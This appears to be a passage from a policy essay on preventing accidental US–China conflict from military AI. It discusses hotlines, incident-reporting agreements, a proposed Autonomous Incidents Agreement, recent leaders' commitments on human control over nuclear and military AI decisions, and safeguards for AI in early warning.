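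The check also fails if the second officer looks at the same screen, or hears the first officer's conclusion before examining the evidence. The destroyer's captain may not have time for a second check. A navy can partly compensate by deciding earlier, for instance by keeping ships far enough from a tense coast to have ten minutes instead of five, though this reduces its ability to patrol.

### Measures between states

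Even if the admiral's staff do all this, the government on the coast still sees only a fleet that has scattered and started scanning the shore with radar. Correcting its misperception requires communicating with it.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can help each side identify who was responsible for an incident and avoid misreading the other. It costs little to run, but using it may reveal a weakness, and it is useless if nobody answers. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of reporting by the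 *South China Morning Post*.

The other side also has to believe the caller, and actions that would spoil a real attack are more convincing than words. Suppose the coastal government thinks an attack and a fault are equally likely. A fleet with a real fault would telephone 90% of the time, and an attacker would make the same call as a trick 60% of the time. The call would then lower the estimated chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%. If half of fleets with a fault but only 5% of attackers would withdraw from the patrol line, a withdrawal alone would lower the estimate from 50% to 9%.

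Governments can agree in advance to report faults promptly. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise about AI would help the other side identify the cause of an incident, and would be most useful in the first minutes, before anyone has reacted. It would fail if the side with the fault had not noticed it, or if lawyers and intelligence officers took two days to approve the message.

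States could also promise not to attack each other's warning and command systems, which would prevent some losses of situational awareness. The promise would be hard to accept because nuclear and conventional systems are entangled, so each side would have to spare equipment that helps its enemy fight a conventional war. It would also be hard to verify in cyberspace, where spying can look like preparation for sabotage. A rule protecting only a few satellites that warn of nuclear attack would be easier to keep than one covering every headquarters.

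### The Autonomous Incidents Agreement

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other and sometimes collided. Under the 1972 agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other, avoid mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and signal their manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met regularly to discuss complaints. Horowitz judges that the agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

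Under the new agreement, governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those they deploy in the field. They would also have a forum for explaining accidents, which is particularly valuable with software because its accidents are hard to tell from deliberate acts. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China could build on their existing talks about maritime incidents.

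The proposal has limits, most of which Horowitz acknowledges. It would work best in peacetime. Information about a system could reveal what it can do, or help a rival improve its own. Violations would also be harder to prove, because nobody can see from outside how much of a drone's behaviour comes from software, whereas a captain in 1972 could see a gun turn towards the ship.

An agreement about autonomous systems might also miss many of the failures that matter most for command and control. The report about the Chinese ship involved no autonomous weapon, and a headquarters can lose its map without one being involved. To cover such cases, governments would also have to report faults in decision-support software, which their armed forces would probably be least willing to disclose.

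### What the United States and China have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. The commitment is in writing, but it is only a sentence in a meeting summary, with no definitions or means of verification.

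In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China committed in writing to create an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) closely matches the White House fact sheet quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese text adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

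These texts commit the governments to set up a channel but do not define an incident or specify who will answer. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither official runs a warning centre, so an urgent military message might need another route. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He says they would probably also need technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

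In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He doubts that either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The military memorandum would apply more directly to a crisis at sea. Officials from the two defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. On 16 November the memorandum was still unfinished because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarizes the Hong Kong newspaper's reporting. Experts cited there consider the existing arrangements suitable for a collision between ships or aircraft, but inadequate for a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

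Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". But no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for better communication about its risks, but does not mention military decisions.

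Bessent's description is also ambiguous, because in the same interview he spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles, while the second probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. For now, the understanding is known from a senior official's account of a conversation, which is weaker evidence of a commitment than the texts of 2024 and September 2026.

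### Human control and accurate information

The 2024 commitment keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control, but it does not cover how the human learns of an attack. Horowitz notes that a country could agree to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launch and still use AI in early warning. Even if both governments kept the commitment, an AI warning system could misread a harmless event as an attack, and a president who believed the warning could order a launch and start a war by mistake.

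The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, had a broader rule. It required a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, so a person would handle the warning as well as the order. But a duty officer who passed on an AI's assessment with no other evidence would arguably satisfy that rule, and so would three officers who each passed it on in turn.

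To protect the accuracy of the information leaders receive, governments could promise that no nuclear warning would reach a leader based on AI output alone, and that every briefing would identify what came from AI. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might share an interest in agreements on human involvement in early warning. Neither could inspect the other's warning centre to check that it was keeping such a promise, but each would have a selfish reason to keep it, since a leader who launches on a false alarm can expect retaliation.
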